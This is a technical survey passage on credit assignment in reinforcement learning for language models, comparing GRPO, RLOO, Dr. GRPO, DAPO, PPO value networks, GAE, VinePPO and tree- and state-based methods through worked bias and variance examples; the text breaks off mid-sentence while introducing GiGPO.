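# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language models: hindsight relabelling, return decomposition and their biases

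## The problem and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the results, and making the kinds of action that scored well more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after a long initial phase of training on text. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, a checker scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt contains many small decisions but usually receives only one score. Credit assignment means working out how much each decision contributed to the outcome. The problem long predates language models. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, a paper about simulated robots, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) cite Marvin Minsky (1961) for the name and attribute the difficulty to the long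 delay between an action and its effect on the reward.

A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, including everything the model wrote and the environment returned. An outcome reward is a score given only at the end of a trajectory, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a single outcome reward may have to cover many of them. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives about 500 tokens for an answer to a school-level word problem and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Recent models can write even more. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists averages per problem from 22,200 tokens for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 80,300 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

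An agent is a language model that works in a loop with an environment such as a code repository or a website. A turn is one model output followed by the environment's reply. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents by several methods and ran them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Depending on the method, the agents averaged 80 to 117 turns per task and wrote roughly 26,000 to 47,000 tokens. Length also depends on the model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports medians of about 40 turns for a model with 30 billion parameters and a little over 70 for one with 550 billion. During one training run, Cui and colleagues logged 9,600 trajectories containing 455,362 turns, or one outcome reward for every 47 turns.

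A 0-or-1 reward carries at most one bit of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts this with pretraining, where every token has its own prediction error to learn from. The reward can also mislead about particular decisions within an answer. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) took mathematical answers by small open models, restarted the model 64 times from each token position, and counted how often it reached the right result. They looked for "cliff tokens", where the chance of success falls sharply. In one answer the chance dropped from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then climbed to 0.80 once the model wrote "But wait" and began to fix its arithmetic. The final answer was correct, so an outcome reward would have been 1 for the whole text, including both cliff tokens. Of 358 answers with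 at least one cliff token, 32.4% still ended correctly.

Failed attempts also mix good and bad steps. Ko and colleagues also took wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B on a set of school-level problems and restarted the model immediately before and immediately after the first cliff token. The model answered correctly 60% of the time when restarted before the token and 23% of the time when restarted after it, so much of the text before the token was usable. Cui and colleagues point out that in coding, a failed trajectory may have located the bug correctly, and a successful one may have broken something and repaired it later.

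### Tokens as actions, turns as actions

Assigning credit requires first defining what counts as an action. The simplest choice is to treat the whole response as a single action. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes early training on human preferences this way, as a decision process of length one in which the model receives a prompt and gives a response, and the episode ends. Because there is only one action, there is no credit to divide.

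The token-level formulation treats a response as a sequence of decisions, one per token. It is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of what follows depend only on the current state and action. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026), the state sₜ is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action aₜ is the next token. The next state is the current text with that token appended, which *From r to Q* (2024) writes as a concatenation. The reward is zero until the model emits its end-of-sequence token, and that step receives the whole score. The only randomness comes from the model's sampling, because the current state and the chosen token together fix the next state.

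For an agent that last property usually fails. A web page may have changed, a test may time out, a user may answer in an unexpected way. The turn-level formulation therefore makes the model's complete output in a turn the action and lets the environment respond with some randomness. It also lets the environment keep part of its state out of view, which turns the process into a partially observable one. In the version that *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses, the environment is in a state sₜ that the agent cannot see, and the agent receives only an observation oₜ. It chooses its action from the history

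hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

and the next state then follows with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). Two transcripts can match word for word while the environments behind them differ, which limits what anyone can infer about causes from text alone.

The token-level formulation nests inside the turn-level one. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopping agent that issues the command "search[queen-sized bed, black]". The whole command is one action at the turn level, but at the token level it is a series of actions, "search", then "[", then "queen", and so on. When tokens are the actions, a learning signal has to travel back over an extremely long sequence. One token-level method took more than ten days to converge on a task where plain imitation of the successful attempts took less than a day. Treating turns as actions shortens the sequence, but the set of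 possible actions becomes every string the model could write. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) separates the question of how much of the outcome each turn deserves from the question of how to spread that share over the turn's tokens. Group-relative training, the common default, avoids both questions by giving every token in a trajectory the same credit.

The two most common turn-level test environments in this literature are ALFWorld and WebShop. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text simulation of household chores, such as finding a potato, heating it and putting it on the counter. It has 3,553 training tasks of six types, and the agent sees only its present surroundings and the effect of its last action. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent reads one of 12,087 written requests, searches, clicks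 and buys, then receives a reward between 0 and 1 at the purchase according to how well the product matches the request.

WebShop's turn-level process has hidden information (the product attributes used in scoring) but no randomness in the replies, because the pages and search engine are deterministic.

### Value, advantage and error

The remaining terms apply at either level. Let h be the context in which the model acts, either the text so far or the history of turns. The policy π is the model treated as a rule that assigns a probability π(a | h) to each possible next action a. The return R is the total reward of a trajectory. Some formulations discount later rewards. Without discounting, if the only reward is an outcome reward, the return equals that reward.

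The value of a position is the expected return from there if the current policy continues:

V(h) = E[R | h]

For a 0-or-1 reward this is the chance of success, the quantity that Ko and colleagues estimated with their 64 restarts. Fixing the next action as well gives the action value Q(h, a) = E[R | h, a], and the advantage is the difference between the two:

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

A positive advantage means that the action left the model better placed than its usual behaviour would have. Most methods in this literature can be read as attempts to estimate the advantage, though not all are described that way, and some actually estimate something else.

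Any such estimate is subject to two kinds of error, bias and variance. Bias is the difference between an estimator's average and the quantity it is meant to estimate. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average from sample to sample, and its square root is the standard deviation. Averaging over more samples reduces variance but not bias. Schulman and colleagues therefore consider bias more harmful. Even with unlimited data, it can prevent an algorithm from converging or make it converge to a poor solution.

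### The policy gradient

Training turns credit into a change of weights through the policy gradient. Write θ for the weights and J(θ) for the expected return, which is the sum of P(τ)R(τ) over all trajectories τ. Since ∇P = P ∇log P,

∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇P(τ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[R ∇log P(τ)]

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its replies. The logarithm makes the product a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on θ:

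∇J = E[ Σₜ R ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

The REINFORCE rule, which Williams published in 1992, raises the log-probability of every action in proportion to the return of the whole trajectory. With 0-or-1 rewards, it raises the log-probability of every action in a successful trajectory and makes no update from a failed one.

A baseline b is a reference score to subtract from the return. It changes nothing on average, provided that it does not depend on the action whose credit is in question:

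E[b(h) ∇log π(a | h)] = b(h) Σₐ π(a | h) ∇log π(a | h) = b(h) Σₐ ∇π(a | h) = b(h) ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are. So

∇J = E[ Σₜ (R − b(hₜ)) ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

The baseline may use anything that happened before the action. It may also use other attempts at the same prompt, as Han and Hu note, since the model samples those independently. The usual choice is the value V(hₜ). Because R averages to Q(hₜ, aₜ) once the history and the action are fixed, replacing R − b(hₜ) with the advantage A(hₜ, aₜ) doesn't change the expected gradient. According to Schulman and colleagues, this gives almost the lowest variance possible, but the true advantage is unknown, so one has to estimate it.

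In the formula, giving a turn some amount of credit is the same as giving each of its tokens that amount, because the log-probability of a turn is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

### Two queries

In a small example that illustrates the trade-offs, an agent sends either query A or query B to a search engine, each with probability 0.5, and then answers a question. The answer is right with probability 0.8 after A and 0.4 after B. The outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

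The starting value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Queries A and B lead to positions worth 0.8 and 0.4, so their true advantages are 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Suppose the training program has no access to the values after the queries and credits the chosen query with the whole outcome minus the baseline of 0.6.

| Query | Answer | Probability | Credit to the query | True advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
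| A | right | 0.40 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| A | wrong | 0.10 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| B | right | 0.20 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| B | wrong | 0.30 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

For query A the average credit is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.2, which equals the true advantage, so the estimate is unbiased. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its standard deviation is 0.4, twice the true advantage. (For query B the standard deviation is about 0.49.) All of this variation comes from randomness in the answer after the query has been chosen. In 30% of trajectories the credit has the wrong sign, because a good query was followed by a bad answer or a bad query by a good one. Averaging over 16 trajectories that used query A would reduce the standard deviation to 0.1.

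The baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. Suppose a single weight θ controls the probability of query A through a logistic curve. At probability 0.5, the slope of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the true gradient of the expected return is 0.1. A one-trajectory estimate of the query's gradient has a variance of 0.14 if it uses the raw outcome and 0.05 if it subtracts the baseline of 0.6. If the true advantage replaces the outcome, every trajectory gives exactly 0.1, whichever query the agent sent, so the variance is zero.

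Credit can be biased by a baseline that depends on the query or by an error in a learned value estimate. Suppose the baseline is 0.8 after query A and 0.4 after query B. Both values are accurate, but the average credit is zero for both queries, so the agent learns nothing about which to send. Or suppose a learned value estimate is 0.3 after A, when the true value is 0.8, and is correct at 0.4 after B. Crediting each query with the estimated change in value, from 0.6 before the query, gives A 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 and B 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. These credits don't vary between samples, but A's is lower than B's, so training shifts probability towards the worse query, and collecting more data would not help.

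The noise problem gets worse with more decisions. If all the randomness lies in the model's own choices, the advantages along a trajectory add up to the outcome minus the starting value. Each advantage averages zero given what came before, so their mean squares add up to the variance of the outcome. In the example, that is 0.04 for the query plus 0.20 for the answer, or 0.24. If the same 0.24 is spread evenly over 80 turns, the typical advantage of a turn is about 0.055, and over 20,000 tokens the typical advantage of a token is about 0.0035. The outcome's standard deviation is still 0.49. In the 80-turn case, it would take about 80 trajectories through the same turn to average the noise down to the size of the signal, and agents on long tasks seldom pass through the same turn twice. Real advantages are not spread evenly. The cliff tokens suggest that a few decisions matter a great deal and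 most hardly at all, so a good credit method can look for those few.

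## Giving every token the same credit

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt and gives every token in an answer the same credit. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as an alternative to proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that requires fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second model, typically about as large as the language model itself, to estimate the value at each token. GRPO doesn't need this model because it uses the other answers as the baseline.

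For each prompt the model samples G answers, and a checker or reward model gives them the rewards R₁ to R_G. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

The hat marks an estimate. Every token of answer i gets the credit Âᵢ. In the original version, the program also divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, Lᵢ, so the update is

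(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ Âᵢ ∇log π(aᵢ,ₜ | hᵢ,ₜ)

The full method also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalises drift from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. With four answers (G = 4), one right and scored 1 and the others wrong and scored 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each token of the right answer gets +1.73 and each token of the wrong ones gets −0.58. If all four answers have the same score, every credit is zero.

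REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) is a slightly older method that Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to language models, treating the whole answer as one action. Its baseline is the mean of the other G − 1 rewards, and it does not divide by the standard deviation:

Âᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/(G−1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

With one right answer in four, the right answer gets a credit of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1/3. Because this baseline leaves out answer i, the gradient estimate is unbiased, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

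### Unbiased but noisy

Uniform credit can be unbiased even though tokens differ in importance. For a token a that follows the text h, the average credit is Q(h, a) − b, which differs from the true advantage by V(h) − b. This difference doesn't depend on which token the model picks, so it drops out of the expected gradient just as a baseline does. Suppose the earlier text has already raised the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.95. The next token will get about +0.65 credit on average, mostly because of earlier tokens, but every alternative would get the same bonus, so on average the bonus favours none of them.

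The bonus does not cancel on any single sample, and longer answers contain more tokens that carry it. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) estimated how the noise grows with length. They assumed that each token adds roughly the same variance V to the gradient and ignored the covariance between tokens, which gives an answer of L tokens a variance of about V × L. When they sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B, the squared distance between each answer's gradient and the average rose roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

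How much this matters depends on the task. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that variance is a smaller problem for pretrained models than for agents that start from random weights, because only a few tokens have much probability at each step. In their experiments on summaries and dialogue, a basic policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO also beat PPO. Those experiments used single replies, though, whereas agents may take 100 turns.

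As in the earlier 80-turn calculation, a longer task leaves the noise in one turn's credit unchanged but shrinks the turn's typical advantage, by a factor of √T if the outcome's variance is spread evenly over T turns. With a binary reward and 100 turns, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is then 10 times worse than in single-turn reasoning. Zhang's survey gives a factor of roughly 100, which is too high for the ratio but right for the number of trajectories needed to average the noise away, since that number grows with the inverse square of the ratio.

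Even this weaker version assumes that influence on the outcome is spread evenly across turns. If one turn decides the outcome and the other 99 are irrelevant, the credit for the decisive turn is no noisier than in a one-turn task. Turns also share weights, so their signals can add up. Suppose that reading error messages carefully helps a little at each of the 100 turns, and that each turn moves the weights in the same direction with 1/10 of the one-turn signal. Together the signals are 100 × 1/10 = 10 times the one-turn signal, while independent noise grows by √100 = 10, so the signal-to-noise ratio for that habit doesn't get worse. Zhang argues similarly later in the same survey that the variance depends on the baseline, the trajectories and the covariance between actions, and that no multiplier based on length alone holds in every case.

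### Self-inclusion and discarded groups

GRPO's baseline includes the answer being scored, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action, but this does little harm. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives a one-line proof that subtracting the full group mean yields exactly (G − 1)/G times the RLOO credit, where G is the group size. All credits shrink by 25% when G = 4 and by 1.6% when G = 64. As long as every group has the same size, a higher learning rate makes up for the difference.

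A group in which every answer has the same score produces no update, and as a model improves, more of its groups are all correct. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, therefore discards groups with identical scores and draws new prompts until the batch is full, a step called dynamic sampling. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed that credit in the remaining groups is biased on average. For example, a very hard prompt may have a true success rate below 1/G, where G is the number of answers in a group. A retained group has at least one right answer, so its mean score is at least 1/G. The baseline is then too high in every retained group for that prompt, and every answer gets too little credit.

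Both effects are easy to separate when G = 4 and the program does not divide by the standard deviation. A correct answer's true advantage is 1 − p, where p is the success rate. Self-inclusion multiplies its average credit by 3/4. The answer then survives the discarding unless the other three are also correct, which has probability p³, so its average credit in a retained group is

(3/4)(1 − p) / (1 − p³)

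| Success rate | True advantage of a correct answer | After self-inclusion | After discarding as well | Correct answers that survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.676 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.429 | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.277 | 27.1% |

At a success rate of 0.1, the credit is about 0.22 too low. Self-inclusion causes all of this shortfall, while discarding raises the credit very slightly. At 0.9, self-inclusion removes 0.025 and discarding adds 0.20, so the credit is almost three times its true value. Yang and colleagues stress that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. That is true of the raw numbers, but here the shortfall comes from a factor of 3/4 that applies to every prompt. Dividing by that factor gives the hard prompt a credit of 0.90, which is the correct value, and the easy prompt 0.37 instead of 0.10.

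The inflated credit on easy prompts does not necessarily distort training. At a success rate of 0.9, only 27.1% of correct answers survive, with an average credit of 0.277. Averaged over all correct answers, this gives 0.271 × 0.277 = 0.075, the same as before discarding, because the discarded groups had zero credit. If the program refills the batch with freshly drawn prompts, as *DAPO* does, prompts with inflated credit appear correspondingly less often, so the average update gets larger but keeps its direction. Resampling the same prompt until it gives a mixed group would preserve the distortion, because each prompt would then appear equally often with its credit still inflated. Yang and colleagues state that there is no bias across all sampled groups, only among the retained ones.

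*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling tilts training towards prompts of medium difficulty, because very hard and very easy ones are usually discarded. Discarding does not cause that tilt, since the lost groups would have contributed nothing to the update. But hard prompts do provide too little signal, and *Reinforce-Ada* addresses this by sampling more answers for them.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

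Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified two further biases in GRPO, one from dividing by length and the other from dividing by the standard deviation. Because the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt, dividing by it gives more weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. They proposed removing both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right".

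Bay and Yearick calculated the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ, when rewards are right-or-wrong. With the division, the update for a prompt is σ times the difference between the average gradients of its correct and incorrect answers. Without it, the update is σ² times that difference. An evenly split group gives the largest update in both cases, but the division narrows the gap between it and less even groups. In effect, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p rather than the average success rate p, and that curve is steepest when p is near 0 or 1.

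The effect of dividing by the standard deviation also depends on group size. If each prompt's success rate depends on a single logistic weight, the average update without the division is 2.8 times as large at a success rate of 0.5 as at 0.1. The division cuts this ratio to about 1.7 with 64 answers per group, but only to about 2.7 with four, because any group of four with both right and wrong answers has a standard deviation of either 0.43 or 0.5. On 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that the division raises the share of the update that goes to extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. This is a bias if the goal is the highest average success rate, but it may also be useful. In their simulated training run, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, where Dr. GRPO stalled.

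Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids the reweighting, since the divisor is the same for every prompt. *DLER* (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to give shorter answers by cutting off long ones. The cut-offs made rewards more variable, and accuracy fell under GRPO's group-by-group normalisation. Switching to batch-wide normalisation stabilised training and restored accuracy.

The harm is clearest when the outcome is random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is highest on average when the model predicts the true probability. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, GRPO pushed the predictions to the lowest or highest value available. PPO, RLOO and GRPO without division by the standard deviation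 learned nearly correct probabilities.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on real laboratory data to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.29 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with the other three methods. Accuracy at a cut-off of 50% was 67% or 68% for all four, so an evaluation of accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

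Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 and, in a group of two answers, the model predicts 0.75 in one and 0.85 in the other. If the event happens, the higher prediction's log score is 0.063 above the group mean. If it doesn't, the score is 0.255 below the mean. The average difference is 0.8 × 0.063 − 0.2 × 0.255, or about −0.001, so the two predictions do about equally well. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the differences to +1 and −1, so the rare, large penalty counts no more than the frequent, small gain. The higher prediction now averages +0.6, and training keeps pushing predictions up.

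### Dividing by length

Length normalisation makes each token's credit depend on the length of the answer. If a group contains two wrong answers, of 500 and 5,000 tokens, each token in the longer one gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one gets. Liu and colleagues argue that this teaches models to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and wrong answers on the test sets were substantially shorter. They also found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they inspected, although PPO's formula doesn't include it.

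*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also supports a link between training on wrong answers and longer outputs. A fine-tuning method that used both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than a version that used only correct ones.

This bias probably doesn't explain all of the growth in length that people have taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with GRPO, with the model it started from. Its correct and wrong answers were both about eight times as long as before, although the bias alone should have shortened the correct ones. Answers are graded only after they are written, so a tendency to write at length that was learned from wrong answers could spread to correct ones. Longer reasoning may also have led to more correct answers.

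There are several alternatives to GRPO's per-answer division by length. *DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, which gives all tokens equal weight, and Dr. GRPO divides by a constant. *λ-GRPO* (2025) treats such fixed rules as heuristics and makes the weighting learnable. With equal weights, long, noisy answers can dominate an update, so He and colleagues weight each answer by the inverse of its length and then rescale the weights to add up to the same total in every group. They call this unbiased and, under their assumptions, the least noisy choice. On an arithmetic puzzle task, adding it to DAPO cut the number of steps needed to reach the same accuracy from 1,000 to 375.

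The claim that the method is unbiased depends on treating length as a fixed property of each sample, unrelated to the direction of its gradient, but length depends on the policy. Within a group, inverse-length weights have exactly the same proportions as GRPO's, so a long wrong answer still gets a lighter penalty per token than a short one. The rescaling instead stops updates from shrinking, as they do in GRPO, when answers grow longer during training. He and colleagues also offer a setting between inverse-length and equal weights, which reduces the length bias but adds noise.

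### Rescaling credit within a group

Several methods from 2026 keep GRPO's groups but adjust the credit afterwards. Yang and colleagues track the model's success rate across batches, use it to judge how hard each prompt is, and strengthen the signal from hard prompts. Their method improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds a simpler rule to DAPO that amplifies the credit for correct answers on hard prompts. Given the arithmetic above, these methods are probably better described as deliberately favouring hard prompts than as removing a bias.

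They also leave credit uniform within each answer. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, use the group to tell turns apart. Their search agents summarise their own history whenever it gets too long, and each summary cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. The program then looks for matching turns in the other trajectories for the same question, for instance searches that returned largely the same documents. It multiplies the credit of a cited turn by a weight:

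- In a successful trajectory, a cited turn gets a boost, and a larger one if at least two successes and no failures cite a matching turn. It gets no boost if any failure cites one.
- In a failed trajectory, a cited turn gets a stronger penalty if at least two failures and no successes cite a matching turn.

All other turns keep the ordinary GRPO credit. Methods that form their groups at matched states reuse trajectories similarly, but without the citations.

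On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that take many searches to answer, Qwen3-32B scored 47.0% with Self-Credit, 33.3% with GRPO and 41.4% with the best competing method. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 40.6%, 27.7% and 32.1%. The test set has only 83 questions, so the lead over the best competitor is about five questions for the larger model and seven for the smaller. Some of the gain over GRPO comes from the summaries, since a method with summaries but uniform credit scored 36.9% with the larger model and 32.1% with the smaller.

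The comparison between trajectories seems to matter more than the citations alone. When Yin and colleagues boosted every cited turn in successful trajectories and skipped the comparison, the smaller model dropped to 28.9%. It scored 32.5% when they kept the comparison but chose the citations at random.

Self-Credit loses the guarantee that made uniform credit attractive, because its weights depend on both the action and the outcome. Suppose half of all trajectories succeed, a cited turn has no effect on the outcome, and the boost doubles its credit in successes. The turn receives 2 × 0.5 in successes and −0.5 in failures, so its average credit is +0.25 when it should be zero. The rule for turns also cited in failed trajectories removes the boost in this case, but only if the program recognises that the turns match. The risk also appeared in practice. Without the extra penalty for repeated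 failures, the smaller model learned to search excessively and failed to commit to an answer, and its accuracy fell to 26.5%.

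## Estimating the chance of success part-way through

Uniform credit is noisy because the credit for one turn includes the luck of all the others. A training program could instead credit each turn with the change in the chance of success from just before the turn to just after it, but it has to estimate those chances. It can train a network to predict them, have the model finish the task several times from the same point, or compare attempts that happened to pass through the same state.

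### Predicting value with a network

PPO's second model, the value network, often starts as a copy of the language model, with a layer that outputs a single number in place of the one that predicts the next token. Training then reduces the squared difference between this number, V̂(hₜ), and the return that the trajectory went on to earn. The network's predictions before and after a step give the temporal-difference residual:

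δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(hₜ₊₁) − V̂(hₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. With an outcome reward and no discounting, the residual is the change in the predicted chance of success, except at the last step, where it is the outcome minus the last prediction.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues analysed, adds up the residuals from step t onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step:

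Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the credit is the immediate change in the prediction, which varies little but is biased if the network is wrong. At λ = 1 with no discounting, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave R − V̂(hₜ), the whole outcome minus a baseline. Errors in the network then add no bias, but the credit includes all the noise in the outcome. A discount factor γ below 1 also reduces variance, but it biases the estimated gradient of the undiscounted return even if the network is perfect.

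The two-query example shows the trade-off when the faulty network predicts 0.3 after query A instead of 0.8. With no discounting, the credit for a query is (1 − λ)V̂ + λR − 0.6, where V̂ is the prediction after the query.

| λ | Average credit to A (true advantage +0.2) | Standard deviation for A | Average credit to B (true advantage −0.2) | Standard deviation for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
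| 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | +0.15 | 0.36 | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| 1 | +0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.49 |

Training favours the better query once λ exceeds 0.2, but the noise grows in proportion to λ.

Even when λ is close to 1, most tokens in a long answer get their credit mainly from changes in the network's predictions. At λ = 0.95, the actual outcome has a weight of only 0.6% in the credit for a token 100 steps before the end, and even less for earlier tokens.

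In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate such predictions are. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on the MATH competition problems and estimated the true value at each reasoning step from 256 continuations. The share of the value network's predictions within 0.05 of the true value rose during training, but only to 65%. The network often rated hopeless positions as good and good ones as hopeless. In another test, they sampled five next steps from one position and checked whether the network rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did about as well as a random choice, which would be right 20% of the time.

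Explained variance, a standard check on value networks, did not reveal the problem. It measures the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9. A network can probably score well by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, whereas the credit for a step depends on small differences between neighbouring positions in one answer. The errors grew towards the end of the answers. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that memorisation helps the network on early steps, which resemble the training data, but not on the more varied later ones.

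### Restarting from the same point

VinePPO replaces the value network with fresh continuations. A language model can resume from any point if it receives the text so far as a prompt, although Zhang notes that this does not restore the exact internal state of the original run. From each position sₜ, the program samples K continuations, η₁ to η_K, and averages their returns:

V̂(sₜ) = (1/K) Σₖ R(ηₖ)

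The advantage is then

Â(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

with γ = 1. This has the same form as GAE at λ = 0, but the value estimates are unbiased, so the expected gradient is correct even with K = 1. The original answer's outcome enters only at the last step. To save computation, Kazemnejad and colleagues calculated one advantage per reasoning step and gave it to all the tokens in that step. The policy doesn't train on the continuations themselves. (Other methods use similar continuations to label steps for a process reward model.)

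More continuations make the estimate more precise. If the true chance of success is p, the observed success rate over K continuations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K), which is largest at p = 0.5. For query A, the estimated advantage is the difference between two such rates, whose true values are 0.8 and 0.6. If the two sets of continuations are independent, the standard error of this difference is √((0.16 + 0.24)/K).

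| K | Standard error of the value after query A | Standard error of the value before the query | Standard error of A's advantage | True advantage of 0.2 in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.245 | 0.316 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.133 | 0.163 | 0.211 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 0.050 | 0.061 | 0.079 | 2.5 |

With nine continuations, the default in VinePPO, the standard error is slightly larger than the advantage. Making the advantage twice its standard error takes 40 continuations at each position. Ko and colleagues needed 64 restarts for similar reasons. The drop from 0.69 to 0.34 at one of their cliff tokens is about 4.2 standard errors with 64 restarts, but would be 1.6 with nine.

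Small values of K can still work in training because the errors average out over many answers. The errors are also smaller when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. With K = 9 continuations and a true value of 0.95, the standard error is 0.07.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B and the smaller RhoMath 1.1B on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets, and the gap was wider on MATH. Its accuracy also improved as K rose from 1 to 3 to 9. Every method trained on 64 answers per question, but VinePPO also generated continuations in addition to these.

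Generating the continuations made each training iteration up to twice as slow as PPO's for the 7B model and up to five times as slow for the 1.1B model. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps with the 7B model and nine times fewer with the 1.1B model, so it took 1.51 and 3.0 times less time overall. It also saved the 112 GB of memory that a 7B value network and its optimiser need. The comparison is fairly well controlled, because Kazemnejad and colleagues kept the settings they had tuned for PPO and changed only the value estimates.

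Running these continuations is much less practical for agents. At 9 continuations per turn, an 80-turn trajectory would need 720, each about half a trajectory long on average, so the total work would equal about 360 extra trajectories. If the outcome's variance were spread evenly over the turns, as in the earlier calculation, it would take about 160 continuations per position just to reduce the error to 0.055, the size of a typical advantage. The program would also have to restore the environment to its earlier state before each continuation.

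Tree-shaped sampling provides some of this information without extra continuations. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025) describes a method called TEMPO, which arranges the answers to one prompt as a tree that branches wherever their text diverges. The value of an opening is the average reward of the answers that begin with it. If four answers share an opening and two are correct, its value is 0.5.

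The limitation is that an opening found in only one answer takes that answer's outcome as its value. If one of the four answers splits off alone and is correct, its value jumps from 0.5 to 1 at the token where it diverged and stays there. That token gets all the credit for anything the model did well afterwards.

### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

Agents often return to the same web page or room, and different attempts at a task pass through many of the same states. Group-in-group policy optimisation (GiGPO), which Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, compares the actions that followed. After collecting a group of trajectories, the program puts all the turns that began in the same state into one subgroup. For each turn it calculates the discounted return from that point:

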